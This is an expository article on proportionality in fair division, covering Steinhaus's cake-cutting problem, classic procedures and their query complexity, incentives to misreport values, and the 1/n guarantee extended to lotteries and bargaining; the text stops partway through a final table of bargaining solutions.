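# Proportionality in fair division: the 1/n guarantee, Pareto optimality and the core

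## Steinhaus's question and the cake model

Proportionality is a criterion of fair division, the field of mathematics and economics that studies how to share something among people who all have a claim to it and may value its parts differently. When n people share a good, a division is proportional if each of them receives a part she values at 1/n of the whole or more. If three heirs have equal claims to a piece of land, for instance, each should get a plot she thinks is worth at least a third of it. Mathematicians first stated the criterion in the 1940s for a single object, which they pictured as a cake. Researchers have since extended it to lotteries, public budgets, elected committees and prediction models that several parties train together. They have also studied how it relates to Pareto optimality, which rules out any outcome that could be improved for someone without making anyone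 else worse off, and to the core, which extends the 1/n guarantee from single people to every group.

### The question of 1944

The two-person rule "one cuts, the other chooses" appears in Hesiod's *Theogony*, where Prometheus divides the meat into two piles and Zeus picks one. Alan Taylor, a mathematician who wrote the introduction to Barbanel's *The Geometry of Efficient Fair Division*, traces the rule further back, to the division of land between Abram and Lot in the Bible. He traces the version with a cake to James Harrington, a seventeenth-century English political theorist. The Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus seems to have been the first to ask for an extension of the rule to three or more people.

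Steinhaus, who was Jewish, was in hiding when he posed the question. The Polish resistance gave him false papers so that he could teach in secret, because the German occupiers had banned higher education for Poles. According to Physics Today's *Hugo Steinhaus*, he also wrote down from memory all the mathematics he knew, in case he did not survive. His wartime refuge was near Gorlice, in southern Poland, although Discover's *Dividing the Spoils* places his work on fair division in Lvov (Lwów in Polish). His colleague Bronisław Knaster was in Lwów, where, according to *Wrocławska szkoła matematyczna*, he first held a professorship and then fed lice at Rudolf Weigl's institute, which made typhus vaccine for the German army. Steinhaus sent Knaster the problem in a letter in 1944.

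Knaster described the letter in a note that he presented in February 1946 and that the Société Polonaise de Mathématique (1947) printed in French in its annals. Steinhaus had observed that both people can protect themselves under the old rule. The cutter can make two parts that she considers equal, and the chooser can take the part that she considers at least as large as the other. Each can therefore secure at least half by her own estimate. Steinhaus called the rules of the division a "procedure" and what a participant does to protect herself under those rules an "effective method". He then asked whether, for every number n of participants, there is a procedure that gives each of them an effective method of securing a part worth at least 1/n by her own estimate. He called such a procedure "pragmatic".

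According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Cake-Division Procedures*, Steinhaus had found a method for three people but could not extend it to four, so he passed the problem on. Knaster and Stefan Banach solved it for every n with a procedure in which the participants take turns trimming a piece and the last to trim it keeps it.

Steinhaus brought the problem to a wider public in September 1947, when he spoke about it at a meeting of the Econometric Society in Washington. His four-page note "The Problem of Fair Division" followed in *Econometrica* in 1948. Segal-Halevi, Nitzan and colleagues (2017), in *Fair and Square*, credit the note with introducing the 1/n requirement. It also presents the Banach–Knaster procedure. Steinhaus claimed that a participant who keeps to the method cannot lose his due part through "the greed, the ignorance, and the envy of other partners", and that even a conspiracy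 of all the others, formed only to wrong him and against their own interests, could not hurt him. English-speaking authors now use "proportional" where Steinhaus used "pragmatic", but the older word lasted in French, as in *Équité et altruisme dans le partage pragmatique* (Moessinger and Koerffy, 1975).

### The cake model

The modern vocabulary is more general than Steinhaus's. An agent is one of the n people whose interests must be respected. An outcome is what the agents end up with, here a division of the cake. An agent's utility is a nonnegative number that measures how much she values an outcome, with zero as the baseline, which here means receiving no cake.

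The cake itself stands for any single good that people can cut anywhere and whose parts may differ: land, say, or an actual cake with icing on one side. Each agent i has a value measure vᵢ, a rule that assigns a number to every part of the cake. The model makes three assumptions about it:

- The whole cake is worth 1 to her.
- Her values are additive. If two parts do not overlap, the two together are worth exactly the sum of what each is worth alone.
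- There are no indivisible points. Any part that is worth something to her contains a smaller part that is worth less, but still something.

A division gives part X₁ to agent 1, part X₂ to agent 2 and so on. Agent i's utility is vᵢ(Xᵢ), so it depends only on her own part. Banach had already put the problem in these terms for Knaster's note. He also assumed that the agents agree on which parts are worthless. Barbanel drops this condition, so one agent may value only the icing and another only the sponge.

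An agent does not need to have such a function in her head. The economist David Gale pointed out that the usual procedures require only that she can compare pieces, provided her comparisons meet three conditions. She can split any piece into any number of parts that she finds equally good. She can trim a better piece until it matches a worse one. And if she prefers A to B and C to D, where A and C do not overlap, she prefers A and C together to B and D together. A fourth condition rules out pieces with infinitely small value: for any piece she prefers to nothing, she could cut the whole cake into finitely many pieces that she likes less than that one. Under these four conditions, some additive value measure without indivisible points always reproduces her preferences.

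A division of the cake is proportional when

vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ 1/n for every agent i.

Each of these n inequalities involves only one agent's measure. If one heir thinks an estate is worth 3 million and another thinks it is worth 4.5 million, then with three heirs the first is due a plot she values at 1 million or more, and the second a plot she values at 1.5 million or more. This does not imply that the second heir gets more out of the land or deserves more of it, and the criterion requires no such comparison. Setting the value of the whole cake to 1 for everyone only simplifies the notation, because multiplying an agent's values by a thousand also multiplies the value she is due by a thousand. A rule that maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would depend on the scale, since an agent could get more cake by using larger numbers.

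A proportional division may not exist if valuations are not additive. Segal-Halevi and colleagues give the example of two heirs dividing a uniform square plot, where each wants to build the largest possible square house and so values a piece of land at the area of the biggest square that fits inside it. If the plot is cut down the middle, each half holds a square of only a quarter of the total area, and no other cut gives both heirs more than that. The land is perfectly divisible, but the values of its two halves do not add up to the value of the whole. Proportionality can also fail when the cake is not fully divisible. If two agents care only about a single cherry that nobody can cut, one of them gets nothing.

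### Cutting and choosing

Two agents, Ada and Ben, are dividing a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla. Ada values the chocolate half at 4/5 and the vanilla half at 1/5. Ben values the chocolate half at 2/5 and the vanilla half at 3/5. Within each flavour, each agent values equal amounts equally.

Suppose Ada cuts. She wants two pieces worth 1/2 each to her, and one way is to put 5/8 of the chocolate on the left and everything else on the right. The left piece is worth 5/8 × 4/5 = 1/2 to her, so the right piece is also worth 1/2. To Ben the left piece is worth 5/8 × 2/5 = 1/4 and the right piece 3/4, so he takes the right one. Ada gets 1/2 by her own valuation and Ben gets 3/4 by his, so the division is proportional.

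If Ben cuts instead, he can put all the chocolate and a sixth of the vanilla on one side. He values that side at 2/5 + 1/10 = 1/2, but Ada values it at 5/6 and takes it. The roles are therefore not equally attractive, because a cutter who plays safe gets exactly half and any surplus goes to the chooser.

The surplus exists only because the two disagree; with identical tastes, each would have received exactly 1/2. Taylor told Discover that Steinhaus was the first to say that differences in people's values make the problem easier to solve. Knaster proved a version of this in his 1946 note. If two agents value some part of the cake differently, some division gives everyone strictly more than 1/n.

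Ada can also try to get more than half. If she believes Ben prefers vanilla, she can cut exactly between the flavours and expect to be left with the chocolate, which is worth 4/5 to her. But if she has misjudged him, or he is spiteful, he takes the chocolate and she gets only 1/5.

### A property and a guarantee

The gamble shows that Steinhaus's question combined two ideas. The first is whether the resulting division is proportional, which anyone who knows the agents' measures can check. The second is whether the procedure guarantees each agent a 1/n share. It does if each agent has a strategy, which she can work out from her own values alone, that gives her at least 1/n whatever the others do.

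A proportional division and a procedure that guarantees each person a proportional share can each occur without the other. Suppose a judge who knows both their tastes gives Ada the chocolate and Ben the vanilla. The division is proportional, at 4/5 and 3/5, but neither of them could have secured a fair share if the judge had been mistaken. Now suppose they cut and choose. Ada gambles by cutting between the flavours, and Ben takes the chocolate out of spite, which leaves Ada with 1/5 and Ben with 2/5. Each could have guaranteed themselves a half, but neither used the method that secures it. Steinhaus added a remark to Knaster's note that those who do not use their methods cannot harm those who do.

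Some theorems about the property alone guarantee much more than cutting and choosing does. In 1946 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that there is always a division in which every agent values every piece at exactly 1/n. This follows quickly from a later theorem of Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz. Each division can be written as a table, with agent i's value for agent j's piece in row i and column j. By the theorem, any weighted average of such tables is also the table of some division, provided that the agents' values are additive over infinitely many parts as well as finitely many. There are n divisions that give the whole cake to one agent, and every entry in the equal-weight average of their tables is 1/n. The proof shows that the division exists but gives the agents no steps for reaching it, a contrast that Taylor calls process versus product.

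Steinhaus wanted a process, and Knaster listed what an agent gains from one. It protects her from her partners' errors of judgement, their tricks and even their plots, and no court or other outsider has to step in. It does not protect her from her own errors. Steinhaus proposed turning the problem into a parlour game with a heap of counters that look alike but have different values marked on their undersides. The players divide the heap without turning the counters over. A player who follows the method is sure of 1/n of the heap as she estimates it, but when she turns her counters over, she may find that she guessed badly.

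The guarantee also does not make honesty the most profitable policy. Segal-Halevi and colleagues note that in their own procedures, an agent who knows the others' valuations may gain by understating hers, just as Ada may gain by cutting between the flavours. An agent who acts on her true values gives up the chance of such gains but is certain of her share.

### Envy-freeness

Ada has half the cake in her own eyes and cannot think that Ben has more. With three people that is no longer assured. At the end of the 1950s the physicist George Gamow and the mathematician Marvin Stern pointed out that under cut-and-choose both people get a piece they consider at least tied for the best, and they asked for a procedure that would do the same for three or more. Economists trace the idea to Duncan Foley, who wrote about it in 1967. A division is envy-free when no agent prefers another agent's share to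 her own:

vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Xⱼ) for all agents i and j.

If values are additive and the agents hand out the whole cake, envy-freeness implies proportionality. Agent i considers none of the n shares better than her own, so

n × vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(X₁) + … + vᵢ(Xₙ) = 1,

and dividing by n gives vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ 1/n. For two agents the converse holds as well. An agent who has at least 1/2 must value the other share at 1/2 or less, because the two sum to 1.

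With three agents, a proportional division need not be envy-free. An agent can value her own share at 11/30, which is more than a third, and the other two shares at 12/30 and 7/30. Steinhaus's method for three agents can produce this kind of result, as Macmillan explains. One agent may leave early with a piece she is content with, while the other two divide the rest by cutting and choosing. Those two will not envy each other, but she may think they split the rest unevenly and that one of them has more than she does.

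An envy-free division can fail to be proportional if either condition in the proof is dropped. If the agents throw the entire cake away, nobody envies anybody, but nobody gets 1/n. The two heirs who want square houses can divide their plot down the middle without envy, but each gets only a quarter of the utility she would get from the whole plot, because her utilities for the two halves do not sum to 1.

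Neyman's theorem implies that a cake always has an envy-free division, because it guarantees a division in which every agent values every piece at 1/n. Finding a procedure that produces an envy-free division is much harder than finding one that guarantees each agent 1/n, and the first envy-free procedure that works for any number of agents dates from 1992.

Proportionality is weaker than envy-freeness, but a proportional division stays proportional after later trades that benefit everyone involved in them. Suppose three people divide some land so that each thinks she has at least a third of its value and nobody envies anybody. A year later, two of them pool their plots and divide them again in a way they both prefer. The third person still has at least a third by her own valuation, but she may now prefer one of the new plots to her own. To keep the division envy-free, she would need a veto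 over her neighbours' trade.

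## Procedures that secure a 1/n share

Cut and choose lets each of two agents secure half of the cake. For larger groups, the best-known procedures are the lone divider, the last diminisher, the moving knife, and divide and conquer. Each of these either gives some agents a piece and lets them leave or splits the group in two, which leaves smaller versions of the same problem.

The proofs follow one agent who acts on her true values. If k agents, including her, still have to share a part R of the cake, her value per head is v(R)/k, where v is her value measure. It starts at 1/n, because n agents share a cake worth 1 to her, and the proofs show that it never falls, whatever the others do. Once she has a part to herself, her value per head is the value of that part, so that part is worth at least 1/n to her. In *No, Cake Cutting Really is a Piece of Cake*, Arndt, Im and colleagues (2026) use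 the name "abundance condition" for the requirement that each of k agents values the part they share at k/n or more.

### The lone divider

In Steinhaus's method for three agents, one of them, the divider, cuts the cake into three pieces that she values at 1/3 each. The other two then mark every piece they would accept, which means every piece worth at least 1/3 to them. Each marks at least one, because three pieces worth less than 1/3 could not add up to 1. What happens next depends on the marks:

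- If one of the two has marked several pieces, the other chooses first, from the pieces she has marked herself. Whatever she takes, the agent with several marks still has an acceptable piece. The divider gets the last piece, which is worth 1/3 to her like the others.
- If each has marked only one piece, at least one piece has no mark, and the divider takes it. Both of the others value it at less than 1/3, so the rest is worth more than 2/3 to each of them. They put the two pieces back together, cut and choose, and each gets more than 1/3.

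Harold Kuhn extended the procedure to any number of agents only in 1967, as Taylor recounts in his introduction to Barbanel. The divider cuts n pieces that she values at 1/n each, and the difficulty is finding out who can leave with a piece they accept. The marriage theorem, a close relative of the theorem Kuhn used, implies that everyone can get a different piece she accepts unless some group of agents accepts fewer pieces between them than the group has members.

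If no group has such a shortfall, everyone takes an acceptable piece and the procedure ends. Otherwise, let S be the group with the largest shortfall, and let s be its size. The divider is not in S, because she accepts all n pieces. Every agent outside S can get a different piece that she accepts and that nobody in S accepts. If some group T outside S had too few such pieces, S and T together would have a larger shortfall than S, which is impossible. The agents outside S take these n − s pieces and leave. Each member of S values each of those pieces at less than 1/n, so she values the rest at more than s/n, or more than 1/n per remaining agent. The members of S then repeat the procedure on the rest with a new divider.

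### The last diminisher

Banach and Knaster's procedure puts the agents in a fixed order. The first cuts a piece from the cake. Each of the others in turn may trim it, returning the trimmings to the cake. The last agent to cut or trim the piece takes it and leaves, and the others repeat the procedure with the remaining cake. When only two agents remain, they cut and choose.

When k agents remain, an agent who cuts first protects herself by cutting a piece worth exactly 1/k of the remaining cake to her. If she instead receives a piece worth more than that to her, she trims it to exactly 1/k, and otherwise she passes. Let v(R) be her value for the remaining cake R. If she ends up with the piece, she has exactly v(R)/k. If someone else does, the piece was worth at most v(R)/k to her after her turn and can only have shrunk since. The other k − 1 agents, including her, then share cake that she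 values at (k − 1)/k × v(R) or more, so her value per head is still at least v(R)/k.

Suppose the cake is the interval from 0 to 1, and Eve, Rita and Lee play in that order. Eve values the whole interval evenly. Rita values only the right half and Lee only the left half, each evenly within that half.

Eve cuts at 1/3. The piece is worth nothing to Rita, so she passes. Lee values it at 2/3, so he trims it to [0, 1/6], which is worth 1/3 to him, and leaves with that. The rest is worth 5/6 to Eve, so she cuts it at 7/12 into two pieces worth 5/12 each to her. Rita values the left piece at only 1/6 and takes the right one, [7/12, 1], which is worth 5/6 to her. Eve gets [1/6, 7/12]. Everyone values their own piece at 1/3 or more, although Lee would prefer Eve's, which he values at 2/3.

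In some descriptions, agents aim for 1/n of the original cake in every round instead of an equal share of what remains. This also guarantees 1/n, but it can leave an agent with less. Under this rule, Eve would have cut at 1/2 in the second round and got only 1/3, while Rita would have got everything she cares about.

### The moving knife

In 1961 Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier replaced the trimming with a knife that moves slowly across the cake. The first agent to call out gets the slice the knife has passed over, and the knife continues for the others. With k agents left, an agent who acts on her true values calls when the slice is worth 1/k of the remaining cake to her. If she calls first, she gets exactly that share. If someone else calls first, the slice taken is worth at most 1/k of the remaining cake to her, so the average value per remaining agent, by her measure, does not fall, just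 as with the last diminisher. With Eve, Rita and Lee, the moving knife produces the same three pieces.

Hill and Morrison (2008), in *Counterexamples in the Theory of Fair Division*, list the assumptions behind the moving-knife procedure: values must be nonnegative and additive, and the value of the slice must grow without jumps as the knife moves. The knife need not be straight, and the cake may be in several pieces. The no-jumps assumption fails if agents care only about the frosting on top and a horizontal knife moves down from above. All of them then call at once, and one gets everything of value. Holding the knife at any other angle avoids the problem.

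The agents have to watch the knife continuously, so the procedure does not consist of a finite number of steps. In a finite version, each agent marks the point where she would call, and the agent with the leftmost mark takes the piece up to that mark. Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2019), in *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting*, call this version "leftmost leaves". More generally, Brânzei and Nisan (2017), in *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting*, showed that a finite number of questions can approximate every known moving-knife procedure to any desired accuracy.

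### Divide and conquer

The last diminisher removes one agent per round. In 1984 the computer scientists Shimon Even and Azaria Paz published a procedure that splits the group in half instead. Suppose an even number k of agents share a part R. Each agent marks the point that divides R into two parts she values equally. The procedure cuts at the k/2-th mark from the left. The owners of the first k/2 marks share the left part and the others share the right part. Both groups repeat the process until each group has one agent.

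An agent in the left group made her mark at or before the cut, so the left part contains everything up to her mark and is worth at least v(R)/2 to her. Only k/2 agents share it, so she values it at no less than v(R)/k per agent. The same argument applies to an agent in the right group, who made her mark at or after the cut. When the number of agents is odd, the marks divide the value unevenly. For example, five agents each mark off 2/5 of the value, and two of them go left and three go right. With three agents, one goes left and two go right, so Eve, Rita and Lee get the same pieces as before.

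### How many questions it takes

Researchers compare procedures by the questions that agents have to answer. They usually use a model named after the mathematicians Jack Robertson and William Webb, which allows two kinds of question. An agent answers a cut question by saying how far a piece must extend from a given point to be worth a given amount to her, and an evaluation question by saying what a given interval is worth to her. As *On Hierarchies of Fairness Notions in Cake Cutting* (2025) explains, cut-and-choose uses one question of each kind.

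The restriction to these two kinds is necessary. Woeginger and Sgall, in *On the Complexity of Cake Cutting*, describe a procedure in which each agent encodes all her marks in the digits of one number and announces it with a single cut. The division then takes only 2n − 1 cuts, but the agents still report all their marks.

In the worst case, the procedures need this many questions:

| Procedure | n agents | 4 agents | 1,024 agents |
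|---|---|---|---|
| Lone divider | n(n² − 1)/3 | 20 | 357,913,600 |
| Last diminisher | n(n + 1)/2 − 1 | 9 | 524,799 |
| Moving knife, with marks | n(n + 1)/2 − 1 | 9 | 524,799 |
| Divide and conquer (n a power of 2) | n log₂ n | 8 | 10,240 |

The lone divider procedure needs the most evaluations when only the divider leaves in each round, because everyone else then has to evaluate nearly every piece again. Under divide and conquer, each agent answers one question per round. Shah notes in lecture slides for a Toronto course that there are only log₂ n rounds, so 1,024 agents need ten.

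No deterministic procedure, meaning one that makes no random choices, can ask far fewer questions in total than divide and conquer. Woeginger and Sgall proved this for procedures that give each agent a single interval. They constructed cakes on which only one left-to-right order of the agents gives everyone 1/n, and any of the n! possible orders may be the right one. If a procedure asks an agent for the point up to which one of these cakes is worth i/n to her, her answer shows only whether her place in the order is before i, exactly i or after i. An evaluation question has only two informative answers, so after q questions a procedure can distinguish at most 3^q orders. It needs 3^q ≥ n!, so q must be at least log₃(n!), which grows in proportion to n log n. For 1,024 agents the minimum is 5,533 questions, a little over half of what divide and conquer uses.

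Heirs have no particular reason to insist on a single interval each, and the proof breaks down if they accept several. *Cake Cutting Really is Not a Piece of Cake*, by Edmonds and Pruhs, closed this gap with a different argument. On a cake of length 1, fewer than half of the n agents can have pieces with a total length above 2/n. The others need a thin piece that is still worth 1/n to them, and finding one can take on the order of log n questions per agent.

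To show this, Edmonds and Pruhs split the cake into thirds, then split each third into thirds, and so on. At every split, one "rich" third holds half of the value and the other two hold a quarter each. A thin piece is valuable enough only if it lies in the rich third at roughly four in ten of the splits leading to it. An adversary who sets the agent's values as the questions arrive can ensure that each question reveals at most two rich thirds on any one path. The order n log n bound holds even if the procedure guarantees each agent only a fixed fraction of 1/n.

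### Fewer cuts

For a long time, researchers focused mainly on the number of cuts and did not count evaluations. Even and Paz conjectured in 1984 that no deterministic procedure could work with a number of cuts proportional to n. In their 1998 textbook, Robertson and Webb said they would bet against any substantial improvement on n log₂ n.

Both turned out to be wrong in 2026. Arndt and colleagues had set out to prove the conjecture, and their argument worked for procedures like divide and conquer, which ask every agent about one position before moving to the next. It failed for procedures that ask one agent about many positions, so they looked for a good procedure of that kind and found Late-Early. It asks two agents for marks at various positions and uses evaluations to find how each mark ranks among everyone else's. These ranks determine where to cut and which agents go to each side. The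 number of cuts per search grows only with the logarithm of the smaller group's size, and the total number of cuts is proportional to n.

Late-Early cannot always preserve the abundance condition. Some agents may enter a group of k whose part they value at only (k − 1)/n. But the procedure ensures that someone in the group can take a piece from the left end that is worth 1/n to her and leave a remainder that satisfies the abundance condition for everyone else, so the part still has a proportional division.

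Late-Early uses on the order of n² evaluations, so it needs more queries in total than divide and conquer. It is an improvement only where cuts are much harder to make than evaluations. Edmonds and Pruhs saw no good reason to assume this for heirs, who may find it as hard to value a given plot as to mark out a plot of a given value. Fewer evaluations may also be enough. In August 2026 Nisarg Shah announced a procedure with a linear number of cuts and on the order of n^(1+ε) evaluations, for any fixed ε above zero. He found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and plans to make the manuscript easier to read before he releases it.

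Randomization can also reduce the number of cuts. Even and Paz gave a randomized procedure that needs only a linear number of cuts on average, but it also needs about n log n evaluations. Arndt, Pruhs and Tran (2026), in *An Ω(n log n) Randomized Lower Bound for Cutting a Cake*, proved that randomized procedures need at least on the order of n log n cuts and evaluations in total if each agent must get a single interval. Whether the same bound holds when shares can consist of several intervals is an open question.

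*Exact Cut Complexity of Equal-Length Proportional Cake Cutting* (2026) studies proportional division with the added requirement that all shares have the same total length. Such a division always exists with 2n − 2 cuts, and some cakes need that many. No deterministic procedure in the Robertson–Webb model can find one for every cake with finitely many questions, but finitely many are enough to get arbitrarily close to 1/n.

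### Honest play and its rivals

Each of the four guarantees depends only on an agent's own values and moves, so, as Steinhaus claimed, even a conspiracy of all the others cannot push her share below 1/n. Lying does not disrupt the procedure either. Woeginger and Sgall note that if an agent's answers fit some possible value measure, the procedure can treat them as true, and if they contradict each other, it can replace them with answers that fit. An agent who lies may get less than 1/n by her real values, but Woeginger and Sgall hold that she then has no right to complain.

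An agent who knows the others' tastes may still prefer to take that risk. Ada, for instance, could get 4/5 by cutting exactly between the chocolate and the vanilla, if Ben then took the vanilla. If she knows that he values the chocolate at 2/5 and the vanilla at 3/5, she can get more by putting all the chocolate and slightly less than a sixth of the vanilla on one side. Ben values that side at just under 2/5 + 1/6 × 3/5 = 1/2, so he takes the other, which is worth slightly more than half to him. Ada keeps a piece worth nearly 4/5 + 1/6 × 1/5 = 5/6 to her.

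Ortega and Segal-Halevi point out that the last diminisher procedure lets an agent gain by trimming dishonestly, without risk and without knowing the others' valuations. Lee acted last in the first round, so nobody could have taken the piece from him. Instead of trimming Eve's piece to 1/6, he could have cut off a tiny sliver and left with almost all of [0, 1/3], which is worth nearly 2/3 to him.

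The wording of the questions can create the same opportunity. Suppose five agents use leftmost leaves, but in each round they are asked to mark 1/5 of the original cake. One agent values the cake evenly, and another has just left with [0, 0.1]. An honest mark at 0.3 secures the first agent 0.2. A mark at 0.325, which cuts off a quarter of the remaining cake, secures her 0.225. If the agents are instead asked to mark an equal share of the remainder, her honest mark is 0.325.

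In *A Dictatorship Theorem for Cake Cutting*, Brânzei and Miltersen studied deterministic procedures in the Robertson–Webb model in which no agent can ever gain by lying. They showed that, under mild technical conditions, such a procedure always gives the whole cake to the same agent when there are two agents, and always leaves at least one agent with nothing when there are more. Agents can therefore sometimes gain by lying in any deterministic Robertson–Webb procedure that meets these conditions and guarantees each agent 1/n.

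Ortega and Segal-Halevi use a weaker standard that rules out only obvious lies. They call a lie obvious if its best possible result beats the best result of honesty, or its worst beats honesty's worst. Cut and choose allows an obvious lie, because an honest cutter always gets exactly half and a dishonest one may get more. Leftmost leaves does not. An honest agent can get almost the whole cake if the others all mark tiny pieces, she never gets less than 1/n, and no lie improves her best or worst result.

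Ortega and Segal-Halevi also count the moving knife as a failure, since an agent who waits a little after the knife reaches her point might do better than one who calls. They compare these choices at the moment the knife arrives, when an honest call brings a fixed amount. *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (2021) reaches the opposite conclusion because it compares complete reports of an agent's values before the knife starts, when honesty might still bring her nearly everything.

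Ortega, Segal-Halevi and Maria Kyropoulou tested in a laboratory whether people respond to such distinctions. Participants acted truthfully in 44% of cases under procedures without obvious lies and in 31% under the others. They manipulated leftmost leaves less often than the last diminisher, by 29 percentage points against two opponents and by 16 against three. However, they were also comparatively honest under the Selfridge–Conway procedure, an envy-free method for three agents that does allow obvious lies, and Ortega and Segal-Halevi have no explanation for this. Even under the procedures without obvious lies, more than half of the choices were untruthful, so many participants gave up a guaranteed 1/n for the chance of more.

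## From a share of the cake to a share of one's best outcome

In cake cutting, each agent gets a piece and compares it with the whole cake. When a town decides where to build a library, there are no pieces to compare with a whole, but each resident has a favorite site. The 1/n guarantee can instead be defined relative to each agent's best outcome, so that she should get at least 1/n of the utility she would get if she made the decision alone.

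### The general definition

Let O be the set of outcomes the agents could choose, and let uᵢ(o) be agent i's utility from outcome o. Ebadian, Freeman and Shah (2024), in *Harm Ratio*, call an outcome o proportional if

uᵢ(o) ≥ (1/n) × uᵢ(o′) for every agent i and every outcome o′ in O.

It is enough to check this for the agent's favorite outcome o′, which gives her the highest utility she can achieve.

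For a cake, O contains every possible division, and uᵢ is the value of agent i's own piece. Her favourite division gives her the whole cake, which is worth 1, so the condition becomes vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ 1/n, as in Steinhaus's version. O can also be a list of candidates for an office, strategies for a company or posts for a website's front page. In *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation* (1973), Weinstein and Zeckhauser had already compared Steinhaus's problem with the division of public forest between hunters and campers, where the aim is to please the hunters as much as possible while guaranteeing the campers a minimum level of enjoyment.

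An agent's best achievable utility depends on what is in O. Suppose three heirs divide an estate under a law that lets no heir take more than half. Each heir's best outcome is then half the estate, so the criterion guarantees each of them a sixth of it instead of a third.

Envy-freeness is harder to extend, because everyone in the town gets the same library and nobody has a share that someone else could prefer to her own. Gul and Pesendorfer (2020), in *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, add that whether anyone envies anyone can depend on how the decision is described. In their example, three colleagues must allocate one premium, one good and one standard desk. If the goods are offices with the desks already in them, the colleague with the standard desk envies the one with the premium desk. If each colleague can use only her own designated office, the premium desk is useless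 to the colleague with the standard one, and she envies nobody. The 1/n criterion gives the same answer under both descriptions, because it depends only on the utilities that the outcomes produce. She values the premium desk at 10 and the standard one at 1, so she gets a tenth of her best achievable utility, less than the third that the criterion requires.

Envy-freeness also stops implying proportionality when agents care about what others receive. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three agents and one item. Agent 1 gets utility 1 if agent 2 has the item, and all other utilities are 0. If agent 3 receives the item, nobody would gain by swapping shares, so the outcome is envy-free. But agent 1 gets 0, when she could have had 1.

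### Drawing lots for the decision

Gul and Pesendorfer also describe a town that has to choose between projects A and B. Half of the inhabitants get utility 1 from A and 0 from B, and the other half get the reverse. Neither project alone is proportional, because it leaves half the town with nothing. If the town flips a coin, everyone has an expected utility of 1/2, which is more than the required 1/n. With ten inhabitants, a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B would also satisfy the criterion, although five of them want B. The criterion applies to each agent separately, and only the core protects groups with a common interest.

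For any finite set of outcomes, drawing lots guarantees each of n agents an expected utility of at least 1/n of her best achievable utility. In a random dictatorship, each agent has a 1/n chance of being drawn, and the group adopts the favourite outcome of whoever is drawn. The guarantee holds because an agent gets her best achievable utility if she is drawn and never gets less than zero otherwise. The agents only have to name their favourites, and nobody gains by lying, because an agent's answer matters only if she is drawn.

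Ebadian and colleagues state the argument more generally, without assuming lotteries. The utility set U contains every vector (u₁(o), …, uₙ(o)) that some outcome produces. A proportional outcome exists if U has two properties:

- U is compact, which means that it is bounded and closed. No agent's utility can grow without limit, and if vectors in U come arbitrarily close to some vector, that vector is in U as well.
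- U is upper convex. For any vectors x and y in U and any α between 0 and 1, U contains a vector z with zᵢ ≥ αxᵢ + (1 − α)yᵢ for every agent i.

Because U is compact, for each agent j, some vector xʲ in U gives j her best achievable utility. In the average of these n vectors, agent i's entry is the sum of her utilities in x¹, …, xⁿ, divided by n. One of those utilities is her best and none is negative, so her entry is at least 1/n of her best.

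The average may not be in U, but by upper convexity, U contains a vector that is at least as good for everyone. To find one, we mix x¹ and x² equally and take a vector in U that is at least as good for everyone as the mixture. We then mix that vector with x³ in the proportions 2/3 and 1/3, and continue in the same way until all n vectors are included. The final vector gives each agent at least 1/n of her best achievable utility.

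If the set of outcomes is not compact, an agent may have no best outcome. For example, if a single agent can receive any fraction of a good except the whole, there is always a slightly better outcome than the one she has.

Convexity would require U to contain the mixture itself, while upper convexity also allows U to contain something better instead. Ebadian and colleagues give the example of two agents who have to share out all of a good but each have no use for more than half of it, so an agent with a fraction x has utility min(1/2, x). The vectors (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2) are in U. Their average, (1/4, 1/4), is not, because an agent with a quarter of the good leaves the other with three quarters, and so with utility 1/2. But splitting the good equally gives (1/2, 1/2), which is better for both than the average.

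Both conditions hold if the agents can choose any lottery over a finite list of outcomes and care only about expected utility. They also hold for cakes, by a theorem of Dubins and Spanier, so agents can divide a cake proportionally without a lottery. They don't both hold if two agents want the same indivisible item and cannot use a lottery. The utility set is then {(1, 0), (0, 1)}, and neither vector gives both agents half of their maximum utility.

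No rule can always guarantee every agent more than 1/n of the value of their best outcome. If each of n agents wants a different outcome and gets nothing from any other, their chances of getting the outcome they want add up to at most 1, so at least one of them has a chance of 1/n or less.

Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin (2021) point out in *Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining* that agents can mix outcomes by dividing time between them or splitting a budget, as well as by lottery. They study what an agent can secure if everyone else works against her, an approach they credit to Steinhaus. When three agents choose among six outcomes by random dictatorship, an agent's worst case is a 1/3 chance of her favourite outcome and a 2/3 chance of her least favourite.

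The group can improve on this by drawing evenly among a, b and some other outcome when two agents name a and the third names b. Each agent still has a 1/3 chance of her favourite and at most a 1/3 chance of her least favourite.

The group could instead let each agent veto one outcome and then draw evenly from the rest. An agent's worst case is then an even draw among her second-, third- and fourth-worst outcomes. The two approaches suit different people:

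- If an agent cares only about her favourite, the others may veto it and leave her with nothing. Random dictatorship guarantees her 1/3.
- If an agent dreads one outcome and likes the other five equally, she can veto the one she dreads and be sure of her best achievable utility. Under random dictatorship, the others may both choose it, and she again gets only 1/3.

Random dictatorship gives both the 1/3 that the criterion requires, so the criterion offers little to someone who mainly wants to avoid a disaster. Bogomolnaia and colleagues think vetoes suit the choice of an expensive infrastructure project or of someone to hold a position for life. They prefer random dictatorship for dividing time between activities or choosing a pair of Roman consuls.

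### Midpoint domination

Economists who study bargaining use almost the same standard. In 1981 Joel Sobel proposed a condition, now known as midpoint domination, that requires each of two bargainers to get at least the average of her best and worst possible utilities. Gul and Pesendorfer explain the midpoint as the result of flipping a coin to decide who becomes dictator. If the worst utility is zero, midpoint domination is the 1/n criterion for two agents. For n agents, the corresponding point lies 1/n of the way from the worst utility to the best.

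Many well-known bargaining solutions satisfy the condition, even when they disagree about everything else. In Gul and Pesendorfer's example, Ann and Bob have a peanut butter cake and a chocolate cake. Ann likes both equally, and Bob is allergic to peanuts. Each person's utility from everything is 1, so one cake is worth 1/2 to Ann, and the chocolate cake is worth 1 to Bob. Ann always gets the peanut butter cake, so the dispute is about the chocolate:

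| Solution | Bob's part of the chocolate cake | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | all | 1/2 | 1 |
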